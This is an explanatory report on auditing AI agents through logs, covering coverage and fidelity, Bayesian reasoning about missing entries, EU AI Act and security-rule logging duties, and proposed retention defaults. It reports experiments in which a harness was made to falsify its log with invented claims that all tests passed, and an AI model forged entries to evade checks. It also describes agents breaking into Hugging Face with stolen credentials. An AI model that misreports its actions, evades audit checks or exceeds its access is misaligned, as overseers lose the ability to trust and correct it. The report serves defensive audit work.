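Signatures, the hash chain and the checkpoint protect the log's integrity, but they don't show that it is complete, because all three remain valid if the agent's software never writes an entry for an action. The two worlds in the coverage proof still have the same records, so signing the log cannot support a claim that the unsigned log did not.

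In the experiment described earlier, Dai and colleagues tested this by making the coding harness aider falsify its own log. Checking the hash chain flagged none of the 28 false logs, while comparing the logs with the sandbox's outside ledger flagged all 28.

Two checks compare the ledger with the harness's log:

1. The first looks for items in the ledger that are missing from the log. It found all 14 missing replies.
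2. The second looks for items in the log that never appeared in the ledger. It found all 14 invented paragraphs, each stating that every test had passed.

Neither check flagged anything in 28 unaltered aider logs. The researchers repeated the 28 falsified runs on a network that the harness could leave only through the program that copies the harness's model traffic into the ledger, and the results were the same.

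Reading the log alone worked much less well for omissions than for fabrications. When asked whether each log was faithful, one AI examiner flagged all 14 fabrications but only 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply. It also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs, so it could not reliably tell logs with a missing reply from honest ones.

The 28 falsifications were an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had changed. The checks also found 109 alterations in 115 altered logs that the researchers had not used to develop them. But with only the exceptions chosen beforehand, the checks flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals too. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness had recorded a final tool result but never sent it to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, one false alarm remained. The later test described above, which raised no false alarms, is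 more convincing because the researchers fixed the rules before running it.

The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass, in two rounds of 50 attempts each. Over both rounds, the original checks caught all 65 attempts that added new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log. The researchers changed the rules slightly after the first round, and the revised checks caught all 50 attempts in the second.

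Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Their own ledger can miss reads, because the sandbox records which files were changed but not which were opened. The ledger would contain a file's contents only if the harness sent them to the model.

### Entries without enough detail

Even a log with an entry for every action may contain too little detail to settle a claim. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues therefore measure fidelity separately from coverage. Fidelity is the average share of necessary details preserved for each recorded action.

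An investigator might need the time, tool name, query and result of each of ten database searches. If the log has all ten entries but only the time and tool name, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 50%. The investigator knows that the agent searched ten times, but not which customers' data it retrieved. If the log instead has only five entries, each with all four details, coverage is 50% and fidelity is 100%. The investigator can name some of the affected customers but can't rule out others.

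Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a detail that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. Recording more events of the same kind does not help. For example, when Outlook synchronises a mail folder, Exchange Online logs the folder but not the individual messages, so any number of these entries would still not show which message an agent used.

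### Recovering authorship from surviving text

When logs are gone, investigators may still have the text that the agents produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to identify which of several agents wrote each part.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely the agent is to choose particular words. These preferences form a statistical pattern. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the finished text, calculates which agent's pattern best fits the words in the window, and looks for points where the best match changes.

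The experiments used groups of four to six agents arranged in three structures. The method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. The overlap between the recovered and true passages was 0.81–0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The recovered order in which agents followed one another scored 0.91–0.95 on a similar scale.

Part of this success comes from marking the text at all. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, assigned about 74–84% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the unmarked text did so for at most 32%.

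Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. With names intact, three attribution methods identified the right agent in 33–54% of marked transcripts. With names removed, they were right in 22–24% using the recovered authorship and 0–4% without it. Recovered authorship clearly helps, but an investigator relying on it would still blame the wrong agent more than three times in four.

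The method also requires honest agents, and the operator has to install the keys before the agents write anything. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the researchers did not test the method against someone trying to remove or forge the marks.

None of this can recover an unlogged read. The pattern identifies who wrote a passage, but opening a file produces no passage. If the text quotes the customer's contract price, that is evidence that the agent obtained the price, but it may have come from an email rather than the contract. If the agent opened the contract and used nothing from it, the text could be the same as if the agent had never opened it. *Auditable Agents* states more generally that later analysis cannot restore a detail that no record contains and that left no trace in the surviving content.

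### Estimating the probability

If an investigator cannot determine whether the agent opened the file, the firm may need to estimate how likely it is that the agent did before deciding whether to warn its customer.

Let p be the probability of a read before anyone checks the log, and let c be the probability that a read would have left an entry that still exists. If there was no read, there will be no entry for it. If there was a read, the probability of finding no entry is 1 − c. Bayes' theorem then gives

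P(read | no entry) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

If p is 0.3, the results are:

| Share of reads logged | Calculation | Probability of a read after finding no entry |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.7) | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7) | 0.18 |
| None | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) | 0.30 |

In 1,000 cases like the first row, the agent would have read the file in 300, and 15 of those reads would be missing from the log. The other 700 cases would also have no entry. The agent would therefore have read the file in 15 of the 715 cases without an entry, or about 2%. In the last row, finding no entry doesn't change the probability of a read, because the log would have been empty whether or not the agent read the file.

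The result also depends on the starting estimate. If an investigator has strong reasons to suspect a read and initially puts its probability at 0.9, finding no entry in a log that captures 95% of reads lowers that probability only to 0.31.

#### Choosing the right coverage figure

A log's average coverage can be badly wrong for a particular action. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the harness SWE-agent had left out 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model requested, so its log covered 91% of them. But 21 of the 37 were calls that the model had sent several at a time, which SWE-agent always rejects without recording, so coverage of those calls was zero. An investigator who initially put the chance of such a request at 30% and used the average would lower it to 4% after finding no entry. The estimate should stay at 30%, because the log would have no entry whether or not the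 model had made the request.

The investigator may also not know whether logging was on. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it was on and recorded 95% of reads, and a 20% chance that it was off. The probability that a read would leave no entry is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24, so finding no entry lowers the estimated probability that the read happened from 0.3 to 0.09.

If an agent is suspected of reading ten files, a working log would almost certainly have recorded at least one of the reads, assuming it misses them independently. But an empty log lowers the estimated probability that the agent read the files only to 0.08, because logging may have been off for all ten reads. Finding out what the logging settings were that week would therefore help more than searching for more files. Similarly, the formula for the chance that packet sampling missed a transfer is useful only if the equipment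 was recording.

#### When the whole log is missing

A missing entry in a working log is evidence that the action didn't happen, but the loss of the whole log can be evidence that it did, if someone had a reason to destroy the log. Suppose an investigator starts with a probability of 0.3 that an agent read a particular file. If the agent had read it, the operator would delete the log half the time. Otherwise, the operator would lose the log 5% of the time. Finding the log missing then raises the probability that the agent read the file to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.81.

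These figures are illustrative, and an investigator would need evidence for them. If the provider automatically deleted the log after 90 days, as it does for every customer, the loss is equally likely in both cases, so the estimate stays at 0.3.

#### Objections to using one number

Some researchers would object to starting with 0.3 when nobody has evidence for it. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) argues that ordinary probability can't represent complete ignorance, since even a 50% probability is information. Belief functions distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An investigator could assign zero belief to both "the agent read the file" and "the agent did not read the file", while being certain that one of them is true.

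This reflects what the firm knows about an unlogged read better than an invented prior does. It is less useful for deciding whether to warn the customer, because the firm can't use it to compare the risk with the cost. The firm could instead repeat the calculation with several priors and check whether its decision changes.

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) still uses probability but gives incomplete evidence less weight. It describes raising the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, to a power between 0 and 1, with 1 for complete evidence. If the surviving records favour a leak by a factor of 20, a power of 0.5 reduces that factor to about 4.5.

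This discount could help when an investigator knows that something important is missing but can't model how it went missing. The investigator then has to choose the power by judgement. When coverage is known, the Bayes calculation above already accounts for the gap, so applying the discount as well would count the gap twice.

### Testing the assumptions

Some of the proofs in Zhao and colleagues depend more than others on trustworthy records. An investigator who trusts the records less has to consider more possible worlds. The proofs that a claim can't be supported still hold, because the two worlds that make the claim undecidable remain possible. The proof that one exception refutes a claim may fail, because the apparent exception could be an error in the records.

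#### Are independent writers accurate and complete?

In a rare test of an independent record, Dai and colleagues found that a model provider's stored copies of model calls were accurate but not always complete. They requested the copies of the 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls (73%), though all 426 matched.

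Microsoft's Copilot Studio had a similar failure, in which the log lacked events that the documentation listed. An investigator therefore needs separate evidence that a log is complete, such as test actions performed during the same period.

An incomplete grant log can appear to contradict a firm's true claim that a person approved every email. If the server loses one grant in 10,000 at random, a firm that sends 200 emails and obtains a separate grant for each has a 2% chance of at least one apparent violation. A firm that sends 10,000 has a 63% chance. A single missing grant is therefore weaker evidence against a firm that sends more emails, so an auditor should look for a second trace of the approval before declaring the claim false.

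A false entry creates a different problem from a missing one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, treats a report of evidence as weaker than the evidence itself, because the witness may be mistaken or lying. Its "lie factor" is the probability that the witness reports evidence that does not exist, divided by the probability that the witness reports evidence that does exist.

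The same reasoning applies to logs. Even if a genuine entry would settle the question, a reported entry can multiply the odds by at most one divided by the lie factor. With a lie factor of 0.01, a reported entry could raise the probability of a read from 0.3 to about 0.98.

#### Who counts as independent?

In the email case, the gateway and the authorization server are independent of the agent's team because other teams run them. That may be enough for the firm's internal auditor. But if a customer accuses the firm as a whole, none of the three logs is an independent record, because the firm controls them all. The customer would need an outside record, such as one from the recipient's mail server, which can confirm that the email was delivered but not that it was approved.

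The case also assumes that every external email passes through the gateway. An agent that can run commands or use a web browser might send a document through an outside mail service instead. The gateway's log could then be complete for its own traffic and still have no record of that email.

#### Did the agent invent an entry or approve its own email?

The model assumes that the audited party never records an action it did not take, but Dai and colleagues made a harness do that. In state C, the agent's own entry helps show that the agent sent the email. An operator has little reason to invent a violation, but a software fault could attach the agent's name to an email that a person sent. A gateway that recorded which program connected to it would provide better evidence.

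The assumption about approvals is harder to defend when an agent works through a person's account. If the agent can use the account manager's signed-in session, it may be able to approve a grant itself. The server would accurately record an approval from that account, and all three logs would match, as in state B, even though no person had approved the email.

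## What existing rules require: the EU AI Act's logging duties and older security rules

Auditors need the right logs to reach a verdict, and some laws and security standards require certain logs to be kept. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has logging duties written for AI systems, which cover the logs that the system itself generates (agent-side logs). Older rules on payment cards, health data and US government networks do not mention AI agents, but they can require logs on the systems that an agent accesses.

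### The three logging articles

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must include events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
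- monitoring the system after it reaches the market
- monitoring its operation while an organisation uses it

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not list the specific events to log.

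Both the provider and the deployer of an AI system have to keep its logs. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Under these definitions, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the provider of an agent does not have to be the company that runs the underlying language model.

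Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws can override this minimum, particularly data protection law, which limits how long a company may hold personal data. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

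Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. A deployer whose only log of a high-risk agent was a standard Microsoft 365 audit log, which is kept for 180 days, would therefore fall one to four days short of six months.

Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their control. If a high-risk agent stored its transcripts on employees' laptops and deleted them after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, the deployer would have to change that setting. If the provider never received a copy, it would have nothing to keep. A separate company that ran the model might also hold a copy, but these articles would require it to keep that copy only if it was also the provider or deployer.

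The duty would improve the record of local side effects, because a transcript is usually the best evidence of them. But none of the three articles requires a deployer to store the log away from the laptop or to protect it from alteration. If someone lost the laptop, the log would be lost too, although the deployer might have broken the law.

### When the duties start

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

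According to the regulation, the delay is due to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. The regulation amended several neighbouring articles but did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

According to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The test is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market, so a company can keep selling an unchanged design without coming under the rules. Software vendors update agents constantly and may well dispute whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

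The rules for Annex I products could also become narrower. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for those products. These include the duties in Articles 12 and 19 but not the deployer's duty in Article 26. Machinery is now treated separately, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements, including those of Article 19, into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

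### Whether an office agent is high-risk

A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses in Annex III, which include ranking job applicants, assessing people's credit and some police work. The fictional account manager's agent, which prepares a renewal offer, fits neither category.

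An agent could still count as high-risk because of how its provider describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the intended purpose set out in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If these present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them.

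On this reading, many general office agents would need Article 12 logs, even at a firm that used them only for renewal offers. The reading is far from settled, because the European Commission published the guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for comment, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore probably could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among several agents.

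A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. If the fictional firm started using a general agent to screen job applicants, even though the agent's provider had clearly excluded that use, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need to ensure the agent could produce the required logs.

A new annex in the 2026 regulation names "Agentic AI" as an example of an emerging technology. The annex's codes describe which systems an assessment body is competent to examine, and they do not make agents high-risk.

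Even if the duties had already applied, they might not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face or the organisations in the Claude incidents, because those agents were all being tested. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exception covers a test that reaches the real internet by accident.

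### An agent that reads a third party's files

Suppose a recruitment firm uses an agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. A design studio gives the firm access to a folder in its cloud storage that holds a reference for a former employee. The agent opens the reference and uses it in the ranking. It also opens a client contract that someone at the studio left in the folder by mistake.

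The log should probably show that the agent read the reference. The reference fits the Act's definition of input data, which is data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on. Monitoring the rankings properly also requires knowing what went into them.

The contract is a harder case because it had no effect on the ranking. The studio could argue that an agent opening files unrelated to its task is the kind of situation the logs should help identify. The firm could reply that Article 12 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that a leaked commercial contract need not involve any of these. The firm's argument is closer to Article 12's wording. An Article 12 log could therefore omit the agent's reading of the contract, which matters most to the studio.

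In practice, a log of every tool call would show both reads. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) includes tool calls among the events that current systems typically log. It argues that these logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who delegated or checked what. A record of delegation would help an investigator decide whether the account manager or the agent sent an email. But Article 12 does not list such details, so the argument is stronger as advice on good logging than as a statement of what the law requires.

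#### What the studio has to do

None of the three articles requires the studio to log the reads. It did not develop the agent and does not use it, so it is neither the provider nor the deployer. The same is true of its cloud storage company. If the studio uses Amazon S3 with the default settings, S3 will not log the reads of either file.

The result would be the same if the folder belonged to the recruitment firm. Article 26(6) covers logs that the AI system generates, but AWS generates the storage log. A deployer could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still have no environment-side record of what its agent read. Letting its own storage or network logs expire would not breach these articles either.

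Even if the Act had applied to the Claude incidents, requiring the provider or deployer to keep logs for six months would not have preserved the affected organisations' logs.

#### Who learns about the read

The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 does not require the deployer to tell the owner of the affected files. Data protection law might require this, but only if the files contained personal data.

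The studio also has no right under these articles to see the firm's log. It can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, and the deployer has to cooperate with that authority. The authority would then examine a log that the agent's own software wrote.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can order the companies it supervises to keep the data and documents it needs to check compliance. Such an order could save only records that still exist, as was true of the 2025 court order that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations.

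Zhao and colleagues list "every external action is logged" among six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. They link this claim to Article 12 but set a stricter test. An auditor would compare the agent's log with an independent record that no external action can bypass, and look for entries missing from either. Article 12 does not require an independent record, so a company can comply with it and still be unable to support the claim.

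#### Suppliers of tools

The Act reaches some outside companies through contracts. Under the amended Article 25(4), a company that supplies a tool or service used in a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the currency service in the fictional case were part of a high-risk agent, its agreement could include a promise to log requests.

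The article does not specifically require that promise, and it exempts tools, other than general-purpose AI models, that are offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many small tool servers would be exempt. The article concerns agreements with the system's provider, so it may not cover a server that an employee connects to the agent later. It does not affect the design studio, which supplies no part of the agent.

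### The standards that would fill in the details

Article 12 leaves so much unspecified that providers are waiting for technical standards to define what a log should contain. Two are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard written to support the Act.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for *prEN 18229-1* and 14 June 2027 for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European edition of the international standard. Both dates are about six months before the first logging duties begin, which leaves little room for another delay.

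According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities, sets requirements, and provides an information model, a shared structure for log entries. This structure could make it much easier to combine logs from several agents, which took Hugging Face's investigators considerable effort. Companies are meant to use the standard with a risk management system. DIN, the German standards body, is preparing a German edition.

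The published summaries do not make clear whether a compliant log must list every file an agent opens. If that depends on each company's risk assessment, two compliant agents could leave very different records of the same task.

According to its summary, prEN 18229-1 is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Like the articles it supports, it would therefore do little about a counterparty's records. Zhao and colleagues also found that the draft standards they examined, on logging and related subjects, specify what a system should record but not which records would settle a particular claim.

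### Rules that depend on the data

Some older security rules apply to whoever holds a certain kind of data, whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent reads it. They can therefore require a counterparty to log an agent's reads, which the AI Act does not require. The rules change, so an investigator needs the version that applied on the day of the read.

#### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. Card companies and banks impose it through their contracts with shops and payment firms; it is not a law. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, requires audit logs to capture every individual user's access to cardholder data, even if the user only reads it. Each entry must record the user, the time, the type of event, where it came from, whether it succeeded, and the data or system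 affected.

Organisations must keep these logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. A year would have been long enough for all four Claude incidents. The standard also requires organisations to promptly detect and respond to logging failures, which should cover faults like the missing events in Copilot Studio.

If an agent read card numbers in a hotel's booking system, the hotel should therefore have a log entry, even if the agent's operator kept no record. The entry would show an employee's name, though, if the agent used that employee's account. The rule covers only card data, so the hotel would not need to log reads of its supplier contracts. Companies often keep card data in as few systems as possible to reduce the cost of compliance, so fewer systems have to log reads.

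#### Health records

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its audit-control standard, in force for about two decades, requires these organisations to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information. Opening a patient's file is plainly such activity, but the rule does not list the events to log, and organisations have some freedom to decide how much detail they need.

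The Security Rule sets no specific retention period for access logs. It requires organisations to keep their security policies for six years, along with written records of actions the rule requires them to document. Many organisations also keep access logs for six years to be safe, but it is debatable whether the rule requires this.

The duty to record activity is especially useful when the agent-side log is kept only briefly, as Cowork's session records are for organisations that have configured Claude for HIPAA. A hospital that began an investigation three months after a session would have to rely on the access log of its patient-record system.

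#### US federal agencies

In August 2021, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, specifying what federal agencies had to log and how long they had to keep the logs. It covered sign-ins, operating systems, network equipment and cloud services, among other sources. Agencies had to keep most categories for 12 months in storage they could search readily and a further 18 months in cheaper, slower storage. They also had to provide relevant logs to CISA and the FBI on request.

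Thirty months is far longer than the AI Act's minimum, but whether an agency has a record of a particular read depends on the category of log. The memorandum also covered operating-system logs, which could help show local side effects. Those logs would more often show that an agent started a program than that it opened a file.

Organizations do not always keep the logs that rules require. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 large agencies had missed the deadline for the most advanced logging level in memorandum M-21-31. The Commerce Department had been subject to the memorandum for almost two years when Storm-0558 read its email, but it still had no record of which messages were opened.

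### Reporting deadlines and the rules compared

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. These deadlines do not in themselves require developers to keep the logs a report would be based on.

| Rule | Who must log | Are reads included? | How long | Gap it touches |
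|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers must build logging into high-risk systems | If relevant to risk or monitoring | No period in this article | Local side effects, through the agent-side log |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers, for logs under their control | As under Article 12 | At least six months | Expired logs, on the agent's side only |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers, for logs under their control | As under Article 12 | At least six months | Expired logs and local side effects, on the agent's side only |
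| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (2024) | Organisations that handle payment card data | Yes, for cardholder data | At least 12 months | Unlogged reads, expired logs, and services that keep no record, for card data only |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors | Yes in general terms, with no list of events | No specific period for access logs | Unlogged reads and services that keep no record, for health data only |
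| M-21-31, as issued in 2021 | US federal agencies | Depends on the category of log | 30 months for most categories | Expired logs and some local side effects |

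## Logging defaults and retention periods that would close the gaps

Few legal logging duties reach the systems that an agent touches, so closing the gaps depends mainly on settings that storage providers, small services and agent operators choose for themselves. These defaults would have preserved most of the missing evidence in the fictional renewal case:

| Gap | Proposed default | Who would adopt it | What would stay unrecorded |
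|---|---|---|---|
| Unlogged reads | Log every read, except by a few named high-volume programs | Storage and mail providers, or their customers | Reads by someone misusing an exempt program's credential |
| Sampling and expiry | Record every connection from machines that run agents, and keep access records for at least a year | Operators and counterparties | The content of the connections, and incidents that nobody suspects within the year |
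| Local side effects | Run the agent in an isolated environment and pass its tool calls through a gateway | Operators | What a permitted command does inside that environment |
| Services that keep no records | Record requests and replies at the operator's gateway | Operators | What the service does with the data afterwards |

### Which reads to log

The simplest policy is to log every read, so no one has to predict which file or caller will matter. At AWS's price, this costs a dollar per million reads. Companies with very heavy traffic have a reason to log less, and can do so by limiting the log to certain files or callers.

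Logging can be narrowed by file, to record only reads of data marked as sensitive. This requires someone to mark the data correctly in advance, and the policy would have missed the design studio's contract, which somebody had left in a shared folder by mistake.

One way to narrow logging by caller is to record only reads made under an agent's identity. This takes few resources and leaves employees' own reading out of the log, but it covers only agents that identify themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and an agent working in the account manager's browser would look like the account manager.

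A safer way to limit read logging by caller is to list the callers to exclude. The company logs every read except those by a few programs that account for most of the traffic, such as a web server that displays product images. The log then includes new and unexpected callers without anyone having to add them.

The next table compares these policies for a hypothetical bucket with a billion reads a day. The web server makes 99.9% of the reads, an agent makes 50, and sensitive files account for a million.

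| Policy | Reads logged per day | Cost per day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every read | 1 billion | $1,000 | Only entries lost through faults |
| Sensitive data only | 1 million | $1 | Sensitive files that nobody marked |
| Agent identities only | 50 | Almost nothing | Agents using a person's credential or a stolen one |
| Every read except the web server's | 1 million | $1 | Anyone using the web server's credential |

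The savings depend on the provider letting customers filter log entries by caller before it charges for them. The company should also restrict the web server's credential to the images, so that an intruder who steals it cannot use it to read contracts without leaving a log entry.

Customers can adopt any of these policies today if their provider supports the filter, but many don't know that their reads go unlogged. A provider could solve that by including some free read logging in its basic service. At AWS's price, logging the first ten million reads a month for free would cost the provider at most $10 a month per customer in lost revenue. Microsoft made a similar change after a major espionage campaign, when it extended its email access log to cheaper licences.

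### Separate credentials for agents

Logging a read is less useful if the entry names the account manager because the agent used the account manager's credentials.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose giving each agent exactly one identifier and its own credentials. The authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and their design relies mostly on existing sign-in standards. In the fictional case, it would work like this:

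1. The firm's identity system gives the agent an identifier and a credential that expires soon.
2. The account manager signs in and approves the agent's access to the customer's folder.
3. The firm's authorization server issues an access token that names the agent in one field and the account manager in another.
4. The agent's software sends this token to the storage service with each request.
5. The storage service checks the token and can write both names in its log.

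Many small services issue static API keys, which the draft calls an "antipattern" for agents, partly because the keys do not show who is using them. The draft also prohibits giving the language model access to the credentials, because a malicious instruction in a file could make the model reveal them.

An identifier in a log also has to refer to the same agent when an investigation starts. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, extends this design to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier and never reassigns it, so an investigator who finds one in a January log can be sure that it didn't pass to another agent in June.

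Giving the agent separate credentials does not help if it can still use the person's. An agent on the account manager's laptop may be able to use a browser that is already signed in to the storage service. The operator therefore has to keep the agent from accessing those sessions, for example by running it in a separate virtual machine.

The system that issues tokens can also provide evidence. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, from the sign-in software company Auth0, describes a store that holds tokens for outside services and logs each time an agent retrieves one. If an agent can get tokens only from that store and never retrieved one for Google Drive, it can't have opened private files there. A retrieval shows only that the agent could have opened them. One token may cover many reads, so the number of retrievals doesn't show how many files the agent opened.

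### Matching entries in two logs

A correlation identifier is a code that the agent's software logs with a tool call and sends with the request, so the service can log it too. An investigator can then match the two entries directly. Hugging Face's investigators had no such code, so they had to match commands in the sandbox to events in their own logs.

If a code appears only in the service's log, the agent-side log may have dropped an entry, or another program may have used the agent's credential. If it appears only in the agent-side log, the request may never have arrived, or the service may have lost its entry.

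An agent that controls the code can omit it or reuse an old one. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) suggests that the access token could carry the code. If the authorization server signs the token, the agent cannot change the code without invalidating the token. But an agent may use one token for many requests, so the token's code would identify only the task. The agent's software would still need to add a separate code to each request.

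Correlation identifiers would have helped little in investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, since intruders have no reason to send them. They are most useful for authorized agents, such as the one preparing the renewal offer.

### Recording every connection

A company can turn off flow log sampling only on the machines that run agents, so it doesn't have to store all its network traffic.

Suppose a company has 100 such machines, each opening 10,000 connections a day, and a flow log entry takes 200 bytes. The logs would grow by 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year. At 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year of logs would cost less than $2 a month.

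An unsampled log would have entries for the agent's short request to the currency service and for a transfer as small as the keys stolen from Hugging Face, but it would not show what either connection contained. If the agent shares a laptop with a person, the log may not distinguish their connections unless the agent has its own network address.

If a company has to log only a sample of agent actions, it should keep a record of the sampling rate, and the date of every change to it, for as long as it keeps the log. Without that record, an empty log is weak evidence that the agent did nothing.

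### Matching retention to detection delay

Nobody has good figures for how long it takes to discover an agent's intrusion and preserve the logs, but a simple model shows how much the retention period matters. If the time from intrusion to preservation follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, a log that keeps entries for R days will have lost the relevant entry in a fraction e^(−R/m) of incidents.

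| Retention period | Entries lost if the average is 60 days | Entries lost if the average is 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 22% | 47% |
| 180 days | 5% | 22% |
| 365 days | 0.2% | 5% |

In this model, doubling the retention period squares the share of entries lost. Very long delays are probably more common in practice than in the model, so even a one-year retention period may lose more entries than the table shows.

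A year is still a reasonable default for records of who accessed what. The longest possible delay in the Claude incidents was 251 days, so keeping logs for a year would have left the affected organisation at least 114 days to find and copy them. At the prices and entry sizes assumed earlier, a firm that logs a million reads a day would pay less than $4 a month to store a year of compressed entries.

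Companies with much more data can keep different logs for different periods. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends three tiers:

- 7 to 14 days for debug logs, which developers use to fix faults
- 30 to 90 days for operational logs, which help investigate incidents
- one to seven years for compliance logs, which support audits and legal disputes

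A record of file reads could belong in either of the last two tiers. If a company classed it as operational and deleted it after 90 days, the company would have nothing left to use in investigating an incident like the January one. It would be better to divide records by sensitivity and size. The company could delete the full text of transcripts after 90 days but keep a short record of each access for a year. Deleting the transcripts would lose some evidence of local side effects.

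### Asking counterparties to preserve their logs

As soon as an operator suspects that its agent has entered someone else's system, it should ask the system's owner to preserve the relevant logs, without waiting to work out what happened. If Anthropic had sent these requests when it identified the first three Claude incidents, three days before it sent its notices, an organisation that kept logs for 90 days could have saved three more days of entries.

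A useful preservation request would give the recipient enough information to find the entries without a full account of the incident:

- the period, in UTC, with a margin on each side
- the network addresses, accounts and key IDs that the agent may have used
- any agent identifiers and correlation identifiers
- the logs to exclude from automatic deletion, including access and network logs

It should also ask what the recipient was logging at the time. An organisation whose read logging was off can say so immediately.

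A request based on a mistaken suspicion uses some of the recipient's staff time and storage, but nobody can restore entries that were deleted before a request arrived. This favours sending requests early, although recipients may start ignoring an operator that sends many false alarms.

The operator needs its own transcripts and flow logs to know whom to ask. Without a contract or court order, the recipient can also refuse. Operators could require regular suppliers by contract to preserve logs, but that would not cover an organisation that an agent enters by accident.

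### Gateways that write their own record

A longer retention period cannot help if no outside system recorded the action. For local side effects and services without logs, the operator can create a record by sending the agent's requests through a gateway. The gateway checks each request against the operator's rules, logs it, forwards it and records the reply.

For the currency service, the gateway's entry would show the customer's name and price leaving the firm and the converted price coming back, even if the service logged nothing. On a laptop, the agent could run in a virtual machine with no direct access to the developer's files. It would have to open the .env file through the gateway, which would record the request.

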